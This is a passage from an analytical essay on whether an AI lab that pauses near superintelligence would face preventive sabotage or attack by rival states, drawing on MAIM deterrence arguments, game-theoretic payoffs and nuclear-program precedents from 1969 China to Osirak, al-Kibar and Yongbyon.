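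Katzke and Futerman argue more carefully for a similar conclusion. They accept, for the sake of argument, two assumptions made by people who want the United States to race. The first is that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and the second is that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. On these assumptions, a nuclear-armed rival would see an American project as a threat to its nuclear deterrent. It might judge that a limited attack, using cyber, conventional or even tactical nuclear weapons, was less dangerous than letting the project finish. Katzke and Futerman also cite a war game about AI races in which the countries that were behind regularly resorted to direct military conflict.

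On these assumptions, the United States could race without a serious risk of war only under one of three conditions, and Katzke and Futerman reject each of them:

- Its rivals might not have grasped what superintelligence means. But then they would not be racing, and the United States would have no need to.
- It might keep its progress secret. That is unlikely when rivals can watch energy use, construction, supply chains and the movements of researchers.
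- Its rivals might think they had a good enough chance of winning. But a race that close would leave no time for safety.

A pause could satisfy the last condition without the danger they attach to it, because a rival that is catching up has something to lose by attacking, and the lab spends the time on safety. Their analysis of espionage also implies that a rival that can steal the lab's work can keep pace and has less need to attack, while a rival that the lab has locked out may see no alternative to force. A pausing lab with poor security might therefore have its model weights stolen but be less likely to have its data centers attacked.

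Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, count preventive war among five catastrophic risks of AI. They think it is especially plausible when a country cannot credibly promise not to use AGI for domination, and they expect the incentive to attack to be strongest when a rival seems about to gain a decisive advantage. They also question how easily a country could gain one, because if AI improves in steps, the leader might need to be many steps ahead before it could dominate everyone else.

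They present their case as a game between two countries that can each race or hold back. Only the order of the payoffs matters, not their exact size.

| Outcome for a country | As advocates of racing see it | Counting the risks of a race | Also doubting a decisive lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| It holds back alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |

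In the first two versions, each country does better by racing whatever the other does, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. In the last, racing alone is no better than joint restraint, but racing is still never worse than holding back, and it is better if the other country might race. The argument therefore also relies on the claim that if one country holds back, its rival becomes more likely to do the same. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum defend this claim partly by arguing that there was no real race in 2025, and they cite research that found little evidence of a Chinese push for AGI. By August 2026, CNAS reported that AGI was moving up Beijing's list of priorities, though it was not yet the guiding aim that it is in Silicon Valley.

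Katzke and Futerman assign joint restraint a higher payoff. In their illustration, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. This is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as it expects the other to. With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will. A unilateral pause might create that much trust. Players cannot attack in either game, so the games show how a pause might persuade a rival to stop racing, and only indirectly how it might prevent a strike.

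The invented numbers for the exposure argument change if the danger comes mainly from the final sprint. If the monthly risk of attack were 30 percent in the last three months of a race and 1 percent during a pause, finishing the race would carry a total risk of 66 percent, and a year's pause only 11 percent. But if the lab then resumed and finished under the same conditions as before, the combined risk would be 70 percent. A temporary pause gives the lab lasting protection only if the two sides use it to change what happens afterward.

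### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

MAIM is the most developed account of why states would attack an AI program. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, proposed it in 2025 with the technology executives Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answered its critics that September in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*.

The argument begins with what a state could do if it alone had superhuman AI scientists and engineers. It could develop new weapons and defenses faster than anyone could respond, and might undermine nuclear deterrence altogether. Its rivals could not rely on assurances that it would use this power peacefully. It might also lose control of its system, which would threaten even its allies. Other states therefore have a strong reason to disrupt the project before it succeeds.

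They most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", which they define as "fully autonomous AI research and development", as distinct from research in which people use AI as an aid. They expect it to be the most likely route to both dominance and disaster. A state that saw its rival approaching a recursion would start with limited interference and climb an *escalation ladder* if the rival carried on. The lower rungs include covert operations that degrade training runs. Open cyberattacks come higher, and physical attacks on data centers are the last resort. Early interference would serve as a warning that worse could follow.

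Nuclear deterrence depends on the threat to retaliate after an attack. Under MAIM, a state instead disrupts the dangerous project itself, so the threat can work even if the victim never learns who did it. Hendrycks and Khoja call such disruption preemption and compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear program, though by the usual definitions it would mostly be prevention.

The MAIM proposal partly describes a situation that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang thought in 2025 great powers were already approaching. Intelligence agencies routinely spy on rival AI programs and prepare cyberattacks on them. Frontier data centers are too large and give off too much heat to be put underground easily, most labs have weak security, and the supply chain for advanced chips is fragile. On this account, MAIM would add clearer red lines, regular talks and eventually verification to a practice that states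 would adopt anyway.

Critics said the MAIM proposal would encourage attacks. Iskander Rehman of RAND and colleagues called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the phrase better describes a bid for total dominance, and that sabotage to prevent one is self-defense. They add that poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would make a race to superintelligence dangerous with or without MAIM.

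The reply is reasonable when a state really is making such a bid, but a government that misreads its rival could give the same justification. Hendrycks and Khoja also expect international norms to become more accepting of sabotage against superintelligence projects. If they do, a state that attacked a paused lab would face milder diplomatic consequences, as long as it could claim the pause was fake.

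Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who think deterrence deserves study, describe a scenario in which one country starts to hide its most advanced work. Its rival wrongly concludes that a particular data center is training the most powerful system so far, and considers firing missiles at it to uphold deterrence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also worry that if labs become resistant to cyberattack and covert sabotage, only the most dangerous options will remain. Whether cyberattack and sabotage would work even now is disputed. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford contrasts MAIM with the clear red line of a nuclear attack.

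### Stopping just below the line

A lab that paused before starting an intelligence recursion would be doing what MAIM is supposed to make it do. Attacking it then would undermine MAIM, because the threat of attack gives a lab a reason to stop only if stopping makes it safer. If rivals maimed labs that had complied, the next lab would have a strong reason to speed up and hide its work. A frightened government might not care much about that precedent, though, if it thought this lab was the only one that mattered.

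Much would depend on what the lab did during the pause. It might halt its training runs but set thousands of AI agents to work on safety research with little human supervision. To outsiders, that could look a lot like a recursion, and some of the results might well make the next model more capable. To stay clearly below the line, the lab would have to keep people visibly in charge of the research or switch off many of its agents.

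Safety researchers usually want labs to protect their weights better, and a pause is a natural time to do it. But Hendrycks and Khoja advise against hardening that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. They argue that a state that hardens its program while refusing transparency and negotiation would confirm its "belligerent intentions". The lab's best option is to add protection against theft while opening its work to outside checks, which is harder than doing either alone.

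Under MAIM, rivals may also have little reason to trust a lab's word. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that wary rivals would accept voluntary halts without "a robust mechanism to detect and deny violations". A lab that stops by itself offers no way to do either unless it arranges for inspection, and a foreign state may decide to rely on its own ability to sabotage the lab to deny violations.

It is also uncertain how much warning a restart would give. David Abecassis, another critic, argued that a recursion could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too quickly for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put the time at months to years, and that if it proved too short, states could set red lines earlier, with a wider margin. A lab that had stopped just short of the old line might then be over the new one without having done any further work, and would have to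 dismantle something to get back below it.

Rehman and colleagues also objected that a state gains little by complying, because halting its program sets it back about as much as having a rival cripple it. This objection applies more to a permanent halt than to a pause. A lab that pauses keeps its data centers, its staff and the option to resume. Keeping these gives it a reason to stop under threat, but also makes the rival uneasy about leaving it alone.

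### Where the two views part

One disagreement is about whether a pause makes completion look nearer or further away, though it could do both. Suppose Chinese analysts thought a lab had 18 months of work left, and the lab's announcement persuades them it has only four. If they expect the pause to last a year, they now expect completion in 16 months instead of 18, which gives them little reason to panic. If they think the pause could end next week, completion could be only about four months away.

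Much therefore depends on whether rivals can believe the pause. Katzke and Futerman are hopeful because they think a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who contributed to the same volume as Kreps, think military and civilian AI are often functionally identical, so inspectors would need intrusive access to economic and military secrets. These claims are partly about different things, since a giant training run is easier to recognize than the purpose of the finished model. Karl Mueller, another contributor, points out that a rival acts on what it believes about a program, even if the belief is wrong. A pause fits the last of the three ways he lists to prevent an attack: protect the program, threaten retaliation, or reassure the rival and reward its restraint.

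The two views also differ on what a rival would infer about American intentions from a pause. The rival could take it as proof that the lab puts safety above victory, or as a careful developer's last check before it uses the system. Past statements would influence that judgment. Katzke and Futerman quote a 2024 essay in which Amodei called for democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". He has also said that Anthropic would stop if it feared its own system. If it did, Chinese leaders would have to decide which statement was the better guide. Even if they chose the more alarming one, they would still have to weigh the risks of attacking a country with nuclear weapons.

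## The case that nuclear-armed rivals would not attack either way

If fear of nuclear war would stop China from bombing an American lab that is racing ahead, it should also stop China from bombing one that has paused. On this view, a pause hardly changes the risk of open attack, because that risk is already low. Most people who argue this way study war rather than AI, and they are less confident that the same fear would prevent sabotage, which is safer for the attacker.

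Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, listed conditions that push states toward preventive war and applied them to three AGI scenarios. They concluded that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, and that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. The more likely attacker is therefore a country that already has AGI, whereas people who worry about a pause fear an attack by a country that is behind.

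A pause could still matter indirectly. If China finished first while the leading American lab was paused, China would hold the monopoly, and a lab that could restart within days would be the most obvious threat to that monopoly.

The low estimate depends on what leaders believe about AI. According to a later version of the paper, quoted by Clark (2025) in *Import AI 430*, an attack is most likely when leaders expect AGI to bring "explosive growth and decisive military advantages", especially if they also expect the change to be fast and the first country's lead to last. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, saw a dilemma for people who work on AI policy, because explaining powerful AI to governments may make them more willing to attack, but keeping them ignorant is hard to defend. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* suggests that doubt about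 the technology might strengthen the pressure for preventive action, or might discourage leaders from taking great risks against a danger whose size and timing are unclear.

### Could AI cancel nuclear deterrence?

James Fearon's 1995 model explains why a declining state might attack a rising one, but in a chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, he doubts that AI would cause a decline steep enough to justify such an attack. Before nuclear weapons, a state had to defeat an enemy's army before it could threaten the enemy's cities, so the state with the larger economy and army usually won. A nuclear state can destroy its enemy's cities even while it is losing on the battlefield. North Korea has 7 percent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon compares conflict between major powers before the bomb to a wrestling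 match, which the stronger side tends to win, and conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, which goes to the side willing to run the greater risk of nuclear war.

To escape this situation, a country with AGI would need either a first strike that disarmed its enemy completely or a nearly perfect defense. Fearon thinks both are unlikely. A disarming strike requires thousands of uncertain steps to go right at once, and nobody can rehearse it. Suppose, for illustration, that a country has 200 nuclear weapons and an attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one, independently of the rest. The attacker would have about a 13 percent chance of destroying them all. Raising that to 90 percent would require a 99.95 percent chance of destroying each weapon.

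The defender can also make the attacker's problem harder by adding decoys, moving its weapons at random and cutting its command systems off from outside networks, none of which requires AGI. Fearon draws on a book by Edward Geist, who argues that perhaps no computer could combine enough sensor data to find every weapon. Missile defense is difficult too, because an enemy can deliver a bomb in other ways. Even a brilliant new weapon design would have to go through factories, training and military bureaucracies before anyone could use it, which would give rivals time to respond.

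In the watcher's calculation, this argument implies a lower L, the loss if the lab finishes, while the danger of retaliation raises c, the cost of attacking. The view that nobody would attack depends on both. Retaliation deters well when the rival has something left to lose, and Fearon argues that a nuclear-armed rival would have something left to lose.

Fearon concedes that AI could weaken the nuclear forces that countries now deploy, which would set off a costly and possibly dangerous arms race, and that in an intense crisis each side might fear that the other was about to strike. He also has no answer to a system that could control people's minds on a large scale, though he considers that fanciful. Karl Mueller stresses that beliefs matter too. Chinese leaders who thought that an American system could neutralize their arsenal might attack to prevent it, even if Fearon was right that it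 couldn't.

### The Soviet threat to China in 1969

The closest precedent is the Soviet Union's threat to China in 1969, when China's nuclear force was small and new. China had tested its first bomb in 1964. On March 2, 1969, Chinese troops fired on a Soviet patrol at Zhenbao, a disputed island in the Ussuri River, and killed about 50 Soviet soldiers. More fighting followed along the border that spring and summer, including a bloody clash in Xinjiang on August 13. *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict, 1969* (Burr 2001) collects 28 declassified American documents that show how the U.S. government followed the crisis.

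A few days after the Xinjiang clash, Boris Davydov, a KGB officer working under diplomatic cover, asked William Stearman, a Vietnam specialist at the State Department, how the United States would react if the Soviet Union attacked China's nuclear weapons facilities. Davydov described such an attack as a way to solve one nuclear proliferation problem. Washington had sounded out Moscow about joint action against the Chinese program earlier in the decade, so the idea was familiar to both governments.

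American officials disagreed about how seriously to take the Soviet question. The State Department told its embassies to listen for similar questions. Its cable quoted an intelligence estimate that there was "at least some chance" of Soviet action against China's nuclear forces, though not a high one, because both sides wanted to avoid full-scale war. On September 10, Secretary of State William Rogers sent President Nixon his department's view that the question was a "curiosity" and that the chance of a strike was less than fifty-fifty. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, objected in the margin of another memo: "Soviets would not ask such questions lightly."

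They also disagreed about whether a strike would be bad for the United States. William Hyland of Kissinger's staff thought a limited war between the two communist powers would be "by no means a disaster" and might solve the problem of China's nuclear weapons. Academic consultants to the State Department warned that an attack could inflame Chinese nationalism, strengthen Mao and destabilize Asia and Europe. They advised the government to avoid any appearance of collusion with Moscow, and Elliot Richardson, the under secretary of state, made that point in a public speech a few days later. Kissinger went further at the end of September and asked Nixon to approve guidance telling American diplomats to deplore reports of a Soviet plan to strike. The guidance may never have gone out, because the crisis was easing by then.

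Some accounts describe a stronger American response, but the evidence for them is weaker. Farley's *1969 Sino-Soviet War* cites the Chinese writer Liu Chenshan's claim that Washington threatened Moscow with nuclear attack if it struck China. Burr's summaries of the documents mention no such threat. American forces did go on a secret nuclear alert in October 1969. According to *Purpose of 1969 Nuclear Alert Remains a Mystery* (2011), one explanation is that Nixon wanted to deter a Soviet strike on China, and another is that he wanted to frighten Moscow into pressuring North Vietnam.

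China took the danger seriously. Premier Zhou Enlai told Washington, through a Pakistani officer, that China would answer an attack with a war that would "know no boundaries". The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Sino Soviet Border Dispute Fact Sheet* (2023) reports that China put its nuclear forces on full alert, for the only time in its history, and that its leaders had left Beijing by October. Zhou had met the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at Beijing's airport in September, and the two governments soon agreed to border talks. To get the talks, China dropped its demand that Moscow recognize the old border agreements as "unequal treaties", and CIA analysts concluded that Beijing had "flinched".

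Nobody without access to the Soviet archives can be sure why no strike came. State Department specialists had judged in June that one was unlikely because it could not "permanently remove the Chinese military threat", and others repeatedly cited the danger of a wider war. Moscow may never have intended to attack. France's foreign minister, Maurice Schumann, told Nixon that the Soviets wanted to "scare China stiff" so that it would negotiate. Burr leaves open whether Davydov was trying to intimidate China or testing the American reaction to a real plan, and Davydov may have been doing both. The Hoover Institution, by contrast, presents Moscow as seriously considering a nuclear strike.

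The case offers some support for the view that a nuclear-armed country is safe from preventive attack. China's force was far smaller than the American arsenal is today, and the Soviet Union still held back despite having strong reason to fear it. But an official estimate put the odds of an attack at somewhat less than even, which is not very comforting, and the Soviet threats did win a concession on the border. China did not halt its nuclear program, and it carried out its first underground nuclear test on September 22, in the middle of the crisis, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*. A modern rival might similarly threaten a lab to win talks, inspections or a share of the technology, without meaning to destroy anything.

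The timing also suggests that China's nuclear progress alone did not cause the crisis, because Moscow began to threaten China's facilities only after the two armies had fought. Similarly, an American lab might be in more danger during a confrontation over Taiwan than at any particular point in its research, whether or not it had paused.

### An unbroken record, with a catch

No state appears ever to have carried out a preventive strike on the weapons program of a country that already had nuclear weapons. In two near exceptions, the attacker was already at war. Iraq fired missiles toward Israel's nuclear reactor at Dimona in 1991, while under attack from an American-led coalition. In June 2025 Ukraine, which was fighting off a Russian invasion, used drones to hit Russian airfields that housed nuclear-capable bombers. Neither country was trying to stop a future capability in peacetime, but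 both cases show that a nuclear arsenal does not deter every attack on strategic sites.

Most preventive strikes on nuclear programs were meant to keep a country from getting the bomb. Once it had one, the main reason to attack was gone, and so was the best opportunity. The absence of later strikes may therefore reflect a missing motive as much as fear of retaliation, which makes the record less reassuring than it looks. With AI, rivals could still have a motive to attack a country that already has thousands of warheads, because it may be months away from a new capability that frightens them. The 1969 Sino-Soviet crisis is unusually useful evidence here, because Moscow still had reason to want China's young arsenal gone. Eisenhower's decision not to fight the Soviet Union in the 1950s is a similar case. Two cases are not many, but in both of them the stronger power did not attack.

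### Delaney's three claims

MAIM assumes that a nuclear-armed country would act against another's AI program. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, breaks the argument into three claims and puts rough odds on each:

1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (70 percent).
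2. If so, China will take action against American AI that delays it by at least six months (60 percent).
3. If both hold, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war (60 percent).

Multiplying these probabilities gives about a 25 percent chance that such threats or attacks keep the United States from developing superintelligence alone. This is Delaney's "descriptive" conclusion. A separate, "normative" conclusion is that the safest likely path is for both countries to advance slowly under the continued threat of sabotage. Whether to accept it depends on how bad one thinks a nuclear war would be, how likely researchers are to solve alignment without extra time, and how one feels about a future shared with China.

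The doubts about each claim help in judging whether rivals would attack a paused lab. On the first claim, Delaney points out that many influential people in China are skeptical that today's kind of language model will lead to superintelligence, so Chinese leaders might not see the danger in time to attack. Nuclear deterrence would also be hard to overcome, for reasons much like Fearon's. On the second claim, China might fear escalation or expect to catch up soon enough to avoid domination. It would also lack a clear threshold for attacking, because a country can raise its computing power gradually. Delaney replies that deterrence can work without an exact threshold, and that small early attacks could show where the threshold is.

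The first two claims alone imply a 42 percent chance that China would both expect to be disempowered and delay American AI by six months or more, so the 25 percent figure is not the chance of an attack. However, Delaney counts cyberattacks and unattributed sabotage as well as missile strikes, and expects more severe actions to be much less likely. These estimates are therefore compatible with a very low chance of open attack.

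Delaney also notes in passing that Washington could give in to Chinese pressure without appearing to, by saying it was holding back because of its own safety concerns. A lab's voluntary pause could provide that cover, making it easier for both governments to step back from a confrontation. But if a lab paused out of caution soon after a suspicious breakdown at one of its data centers, Chinese officials might wrongly conclude that sabotage had worked and try it again when the lab restarted.

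### How much time an attack would buy

Even a rival willing to accept the risk would weigh what it stood to gain. A quantitative model from July 2026 estimates how much destroying computing capacity would delay superintelligence in the United States and China. It combines a forecast of worldwide computing power with data on large data centers and a model of how quickly algorithms improve. In the model, China starts with about 14 percent of the world's AI computing power, and its share falls to 9 percent by the time of an attack. The model compares three levels of attack: a limited one on either existing computing capacity or chip production, a larger one on both, and a sustained campaign that keeps destroying new capacity as it appears.

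In most scenarios, an attack delays superintelligence by one to five years. An attack in the last year before completion never delays it by more than three years. Destroying only existing data centers achieves little, even if it eliminates 90 percent of a country's capacity, because so much new capacity comes online every year. Attacking chip production has a longer-lasting effect, but it is most useful early, when few leaders would yet believe that the danger justified a war.

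The loss fades fast because computing power is growing so quickly. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a country has 100 units of computing power and expects to have 250 a year later. If an attacker destroys 90 units but cannot stop new construction, the country ends the year with 160 units, which at that rate of growth puts it about six months behind where it would have been. A year later, it has 535 units instead of 625 and is about two months behind.

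A government could recover even faster by giving most of the remaining computing power to its leading lab. In the model, giving the lab nine-tenths of that power nearly cancels the effect of the larger attack. After a limited attack on chip production alone, the leading lab can end up with more computing power than it would have had without an attack. An attack would have to hit dozens of sites to gain several years, and according to the study, a Chinese attack on that scale is almost infeasible. It would also damage the chip supply China depends on.

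These estimates assume that the country under attack continues as fast as it can. Investors might instead refuse to pay for buildings that a foreign government was bombing, and their own government might not replace the money. The model also covers only computing power, so it doesn't estimate the effect of an attack that frightened away researchers or corrupted an AI model without anyone noticing. Its results depend heavily on its forecast of how fast algorithms improve. Its broad finding is still hard to dispute, because bombing buildings does not erase what researchers have learned.

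A pause further reduces the value of an attack, because an attack delays a lab less when the lab is already idle. If the lab plans to stop for a year and can replace the damaged equipment in nine months, a strike on the first day of the pause may not delay its next model. A rival that wanted only to delay the lab would do better to wait until the lab was about to restart. But if the rival doubted that the lab had really stopped, it could not count on knowing when a restart was near.

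The model's reasoning also weakens the case for attacking as a last resort. If Chinese leaders expected to be dominated in six months, an attack might gain them three years, during which the United States would be richer, angrier and more determined to finish. They would need a plan for those years, such as catching up or negotiating a settlement, and the attack would have made a settlement harder.

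### The data centers in the Gulf

In March 2026 Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, during the war that the United States and Israel had begun against Iran in late February. The strikes showed that a state would treat an American company's data centers as military targets even though the United States has nuclear weapons.

Iran's attacks on data centers in the Gulf are weak evidence about prevention, however. Iran was already at war, so it had much less to lose from escalation than a government deciding whether to start a war over an unfinished model in Virginia or Texas. The United States was also less likely to respond to attacks in the Gulf as it would to an attack on its own territory. And the data centers provided commercial cloud services, so the attacks can be explained without supposing that Iran was trying to delay a future AI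 system.

The Gulf strikes fit better with a danger that Mueller mentions briefly. In a war over Taiwan, either side might attack the other's AI industry to weaken its economy or force it to negotiate, whatever it thought about AGI. Delaney expects attacks on AI infrastructure to seem less outlandish once fighting has started. If such a war broke out during a pause, the pause would not have caused the attack, but it would offer little protection from it.

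### Sabotage and desperation

The argument from retaliation is strongest for attacks that everyone can see. A country could not bomb an American data center anonymously, but it might damage one in a way that looked like an accident or left room for doubt. Mueller thinks there must be some threshold below which an attack would carry little or no risk of a nuclear response, although neither side would know in advance exactly where it was. China's own nuclear arsenal would make the United States more hesitant to escalate, which may protect China from retaliation for sabotage.

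There is a precedent for covert action against a nuclear-armed country. The United States reportedly stepped up cyber and electronic sabotage of North Korea's missile program in 2014, years after North Korea's first nuclear test. But North Korea was much less able to retaliate in kind than the United States or China would be.

The watcher might sabotage the lab even if it would not attack openly. Suppose the watcher would lose 100 if the lab finished, and there is a 40 percent chance that the lab will finish before the watcher gets another opportunity to act. An open attack with a 60 percent chance of working would reduce the watcher's expected loss by 24, but the expected harm from retaliation would be 60. Sabotage with a 20 percent chance of working would reduce the expected loss by only 8, but the expected harm from retaliation would be 6, because the watcher would probably escape blame.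 If a pause that the watcher believed in cut the chance of completion to 10 percent, sabotage would reduce the expected loss by only 2, and the watcher would leave the lab alone.

With these invented numbers, open attack is never worthwhile, with or without a pause, but the pause determines whether sabotage is. The claim that a pause doesn't matter is therefore much stronger for open attack than for sabotage. Mueller observes that attacks subtle enough to hide may also do less damage, and a small setback might not be worth the risk of discovery. The threat of retaliation in kind wouldn't necessarily deter sabotage, though, because a country that was losing the race might gladly accept equal damage to both sides' AI programs.

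The other reply is that some governments accept terrible risks when the alternative looks worse. Mueller's example is Japan, whose leaders chose a disastrous war in 1941 over the status quo. He finds it plausible that Chinese leaders facing a decisive defeat in AI could feel the same. Drawing on Fearon's earlier work, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* also argues that commitment problems create a significant risk of war before one state reaches superintelligence.

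Nuclear weapons could even make an attack seem more urgent. If Chinese leaders thought an American system would make their arsenal useless in two years, they might take the grave risk of attacking while the arsenal could still limit the American response. Fearon would answer that their arsenal was not about to become useless, and he may well be right. But that would restrain Chinese leaders only if they believed it, and a lab that had just paused out of fear of its own system would give them a reason to doubt it.

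### Stealing the model instead

A government that feared falling behind would often gain more from copying a lab's work than from damaging it. Copying would also carry much less risk of war, since governments expect their rivals to spy. Mueller suggests that China might be content to let the United States reach AGI first and then follow quickly, confident that it would make better use of the technology. In that case, sabotage would be counterproductive and stealing research would be a priority. China could also lose the access it already had if it attacked, because a lab that discovered the intrusion would search its networks and tighten its security.

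China would still be at a disadvantage after copying the weights. It has far fewer advanced chips, so it could run fewer copies of the model and would automate research more slowly. It would also lack much of the knowledge needed to train the next model. Delaney lists theft well into a period of automated research as a reason China might never need to attack, but also warns that its chip shortage could keep it from competing even with identical models. A rival that stole the model and still fell behind would face the same decision about whether to attack, but with a better understanding of its opponent's capabilities.

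A pause makes a stolen model more valuable. When a lab is working at full speed, a stolen model might be out of date within a few months. A copy taken on the first day of a yearlong pause would match the lab's best model for at least a year, and the thief could spend that time improving it. Because this would help a rival catch up quickly, the rival has a reason to want the pause to continue. Destroying the data center would put that advantage at risk, partly because an alarmed American government might order the lab to restart.

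Theft may also get harder as the pause goes on, if the lab uses the time to improve its security. A rival that expected this would try to steal the weights in the first few weeks. Better security would protect the American lead, but it might also cut off the rival's best source of information about whether work had stopped. For the same reason, Delaney says people who prefer MAIM to an American race might not want labs to reach the highest level of security.

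If an American lab paused because it couldn't control its model, running a stolen copy would expose China to the same danger. Chinese leaders who didn't believe the lab's explanation would still see a powerful system they could steal. Their researchers could test the copy under tight restrictions before the government decided whether to use it. If it proved as hard to control as the lab had said, the government would have evidence about why the lab paused that didn't depend on trusting an American company.

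## How nearness to completion shaped attacks on nuclear programs

The fear that a late pause would expose a lab to attack assumes that states attack a rival's program when it is nearly finished. If that is right, a lab that pauses just short of a decisive capability does so at the worst possible time. The history of nuclear programs can test this assumption, but "nearly finished" can mean two things. A program may be close to producing a usable weapon, or close to the point after which an attack would no longer work or would cause harm the attacker wants to avoid, such as radioactive fallout over a city. A program can reach these two points years apart.

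Israel bombed unfinished reactors in Iraq in 1981 and in Syria in 2007. The United States prepared to bomb a North Korean reactor in 1994 but negotiated instead. In the late 1940s, the United States did not come close to attacking the Soviet Union before it built a bomb, partly because American officials thought the bomb was years away.

### Iraq, 1979 to 1981

In 1975 France agreed to sell Iraq a 70-megawatt research reactor, known as Osirak. Plutonium forms in uranium while a reactor runs, and several kilograms of it can make a bomb. Iraq had wanted a type of reactor that would have produced enough plutonium for five to eight warheads a year, according to Reiter's *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*. The French model was much less suited to making plutonium for weapons. Even so, Saddam Hussein, then Iraq's vice president, publicly called the purchase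 the first real step toward an Arab atomic weapon.

Israel had almost six years to act, and it began with sabotage. In April 1979 it bombed the reactor's core while it was awaiting shipment at the French port of La Seyne-sur-Mer, as Fields recounts in *Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981*. The explosion damaged the core without destroying it, and France and Iraq continued the project. Iraq was then many years from a bomb, and the reactor was more than two years from starting up. But the core was about to leave for a site near Baghdad, where Israeli agents would have found it much harder to reach.

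Iran attacked next, in September 1980, during the first days of its war with Iraq. Its jets hit the nuclear research center and a power station, but the CIA judged that they had struck "only secondary buildings" at the nuclear site. Highly enriched uranium fuel for the reactor had arrived from France in July, so the program had recently advanced, but the outbreak of war is a simpler explanation for the raid's timing. Afterward Iraq barred inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for a few months, saying the building was unsafe. Some French technicians stayed, and the agency later accounted for all the fuel.

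On June 7, 1981, eight Israeli F-16s destroyed the reactor in less than two minutes, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Iraq had the fuel but had not yet started the reactor. Israel's government said that start-up was due in July or September, and that bombing a running reactor would have sent a wave of radioactivity over Baghdad.

Reiter collected estimates of how quickly the reactor could have produced plutonium, and they varied eightfold. A sophisticated bomb would need at least five kilograms, so dividing five kilograms by each estimate shows roughly how long each government thought the reactor would take to produce enough for one.

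| Source of the estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to produce 5 kg |
|---|---|---|
| Israel | 8 kg | 7 to 8 months |
| France | 4 kg | 15 months |
| Iraq | 2 kg | 2.5 years |
| CIA | 1 kg | 5 years |

Shortly after the strike, the Congressional Research Service gave a far longer estimate of 10 to 30 years. The CIA thought Iraq could raise the output to about ten kilograms by surrounding the core with uranium, but that the French or the IAEA would probably notice. To make a single bomb, Iraq would also have had to hide some 1,200 movements of radioactive rods in and out of the reactor pool while French technicians were on site every day.

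Even by Israel's own figures, Iraq would have had to run the reactor for most of a year, extract the plutonium and then build a working device. Iraq was perhaps only weeks from a running reactor but still years from a bomb. Israel had good intelligence on the construction schedule, which a foreign supplier controlled, but much weaker intelligence on how the reactor would lead to a weapon.

The deadline may have been less firm than Israel claimed. Richard Wilson, an American physicist who inspected the ruins in December 1982, disputed that bombing a working reactor would have spread fallout over Baghdad. Prime Minister Menachem Begin also had a political reason to act in June, whatever the state of the reactor. He faced an election on June 30 and feared that his opponent, Shimon Peres, would never order the raid.

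The Israeli debate bears directly on a pause because an apparent delay in the program strengthened the opponents of an attack. When the immediate danger seemed to have receded, the heads of military intelligence and of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, pressed Begin to call off the strike, but he resisted.

### Syria, 2007

Israel had much less time to consider the Syrian reactor. Syria had been building it in secret for years, with North Korean help, at al-Kibar on the Euphrates. In March 2007, Israeli intelligence obtained photographs from inside the building. They showed a gas-graphite reactor much like North Korea's, a design well suited to making plutonium. Israel asked the United States to bomb it. President George W. Bush declined, partly because American analysts doubted that Syria had a weapons program to go with it, and Israel destroyed the building on its own on September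 6.

American officials later said that the reactor had been within weeks or months of operating and that Syria had not yet loaded it with fuel. Israeli leaders wanted to strike before it began operating because they feared that bombing it afterward would contaminate the Euphrates. They also worried that if word leaked to Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, that Israel knew about the site, he could defend it or move civilians in, and a strike would no longer be easy.

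Syria was closer to a working reactor than to a bomb. It would have had to run the reactor for many months and then extract the plutonium, and nobody ever found a plant for doing that. Israel had excellent intelligence on what the building was, but only after most of it had been built. Israel struck about six months after seeing the photographs, so the strike came late partly because Israel found the reactor late. If Israel had found it in 2003, it might have tried diplomacy or sabotage first, as it did with Iraq, or it might have bombed the building then.

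### North Korea, 1994

North Korea had been running a small reactor at Yongbyon since 1986. The United States suspected that it had removed fuel from the reactor during a long shutdown in 1989 and extracted plutonium. By the end of 1993, most American intelligence agencies thought it more likely than not that North Korea already had one or two bombs, though the State Department's analysts disagreed. American analysts knew what the reactor could produce but not what had happened to the fuel.

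The crisis came in May 1994, when North Korea began unloading about 8,000 fuel rods. The rods held enough plutonium for roughly five or six more bombs, and unloading them without proper inspection destroyed evidence of what the North had done in 1989. The fuel had to cool before it could be processed. Once North Korea had extracted the plutonium, it could hide it anywhere in the country, and bombing Yongbyon would no longer destroy it.

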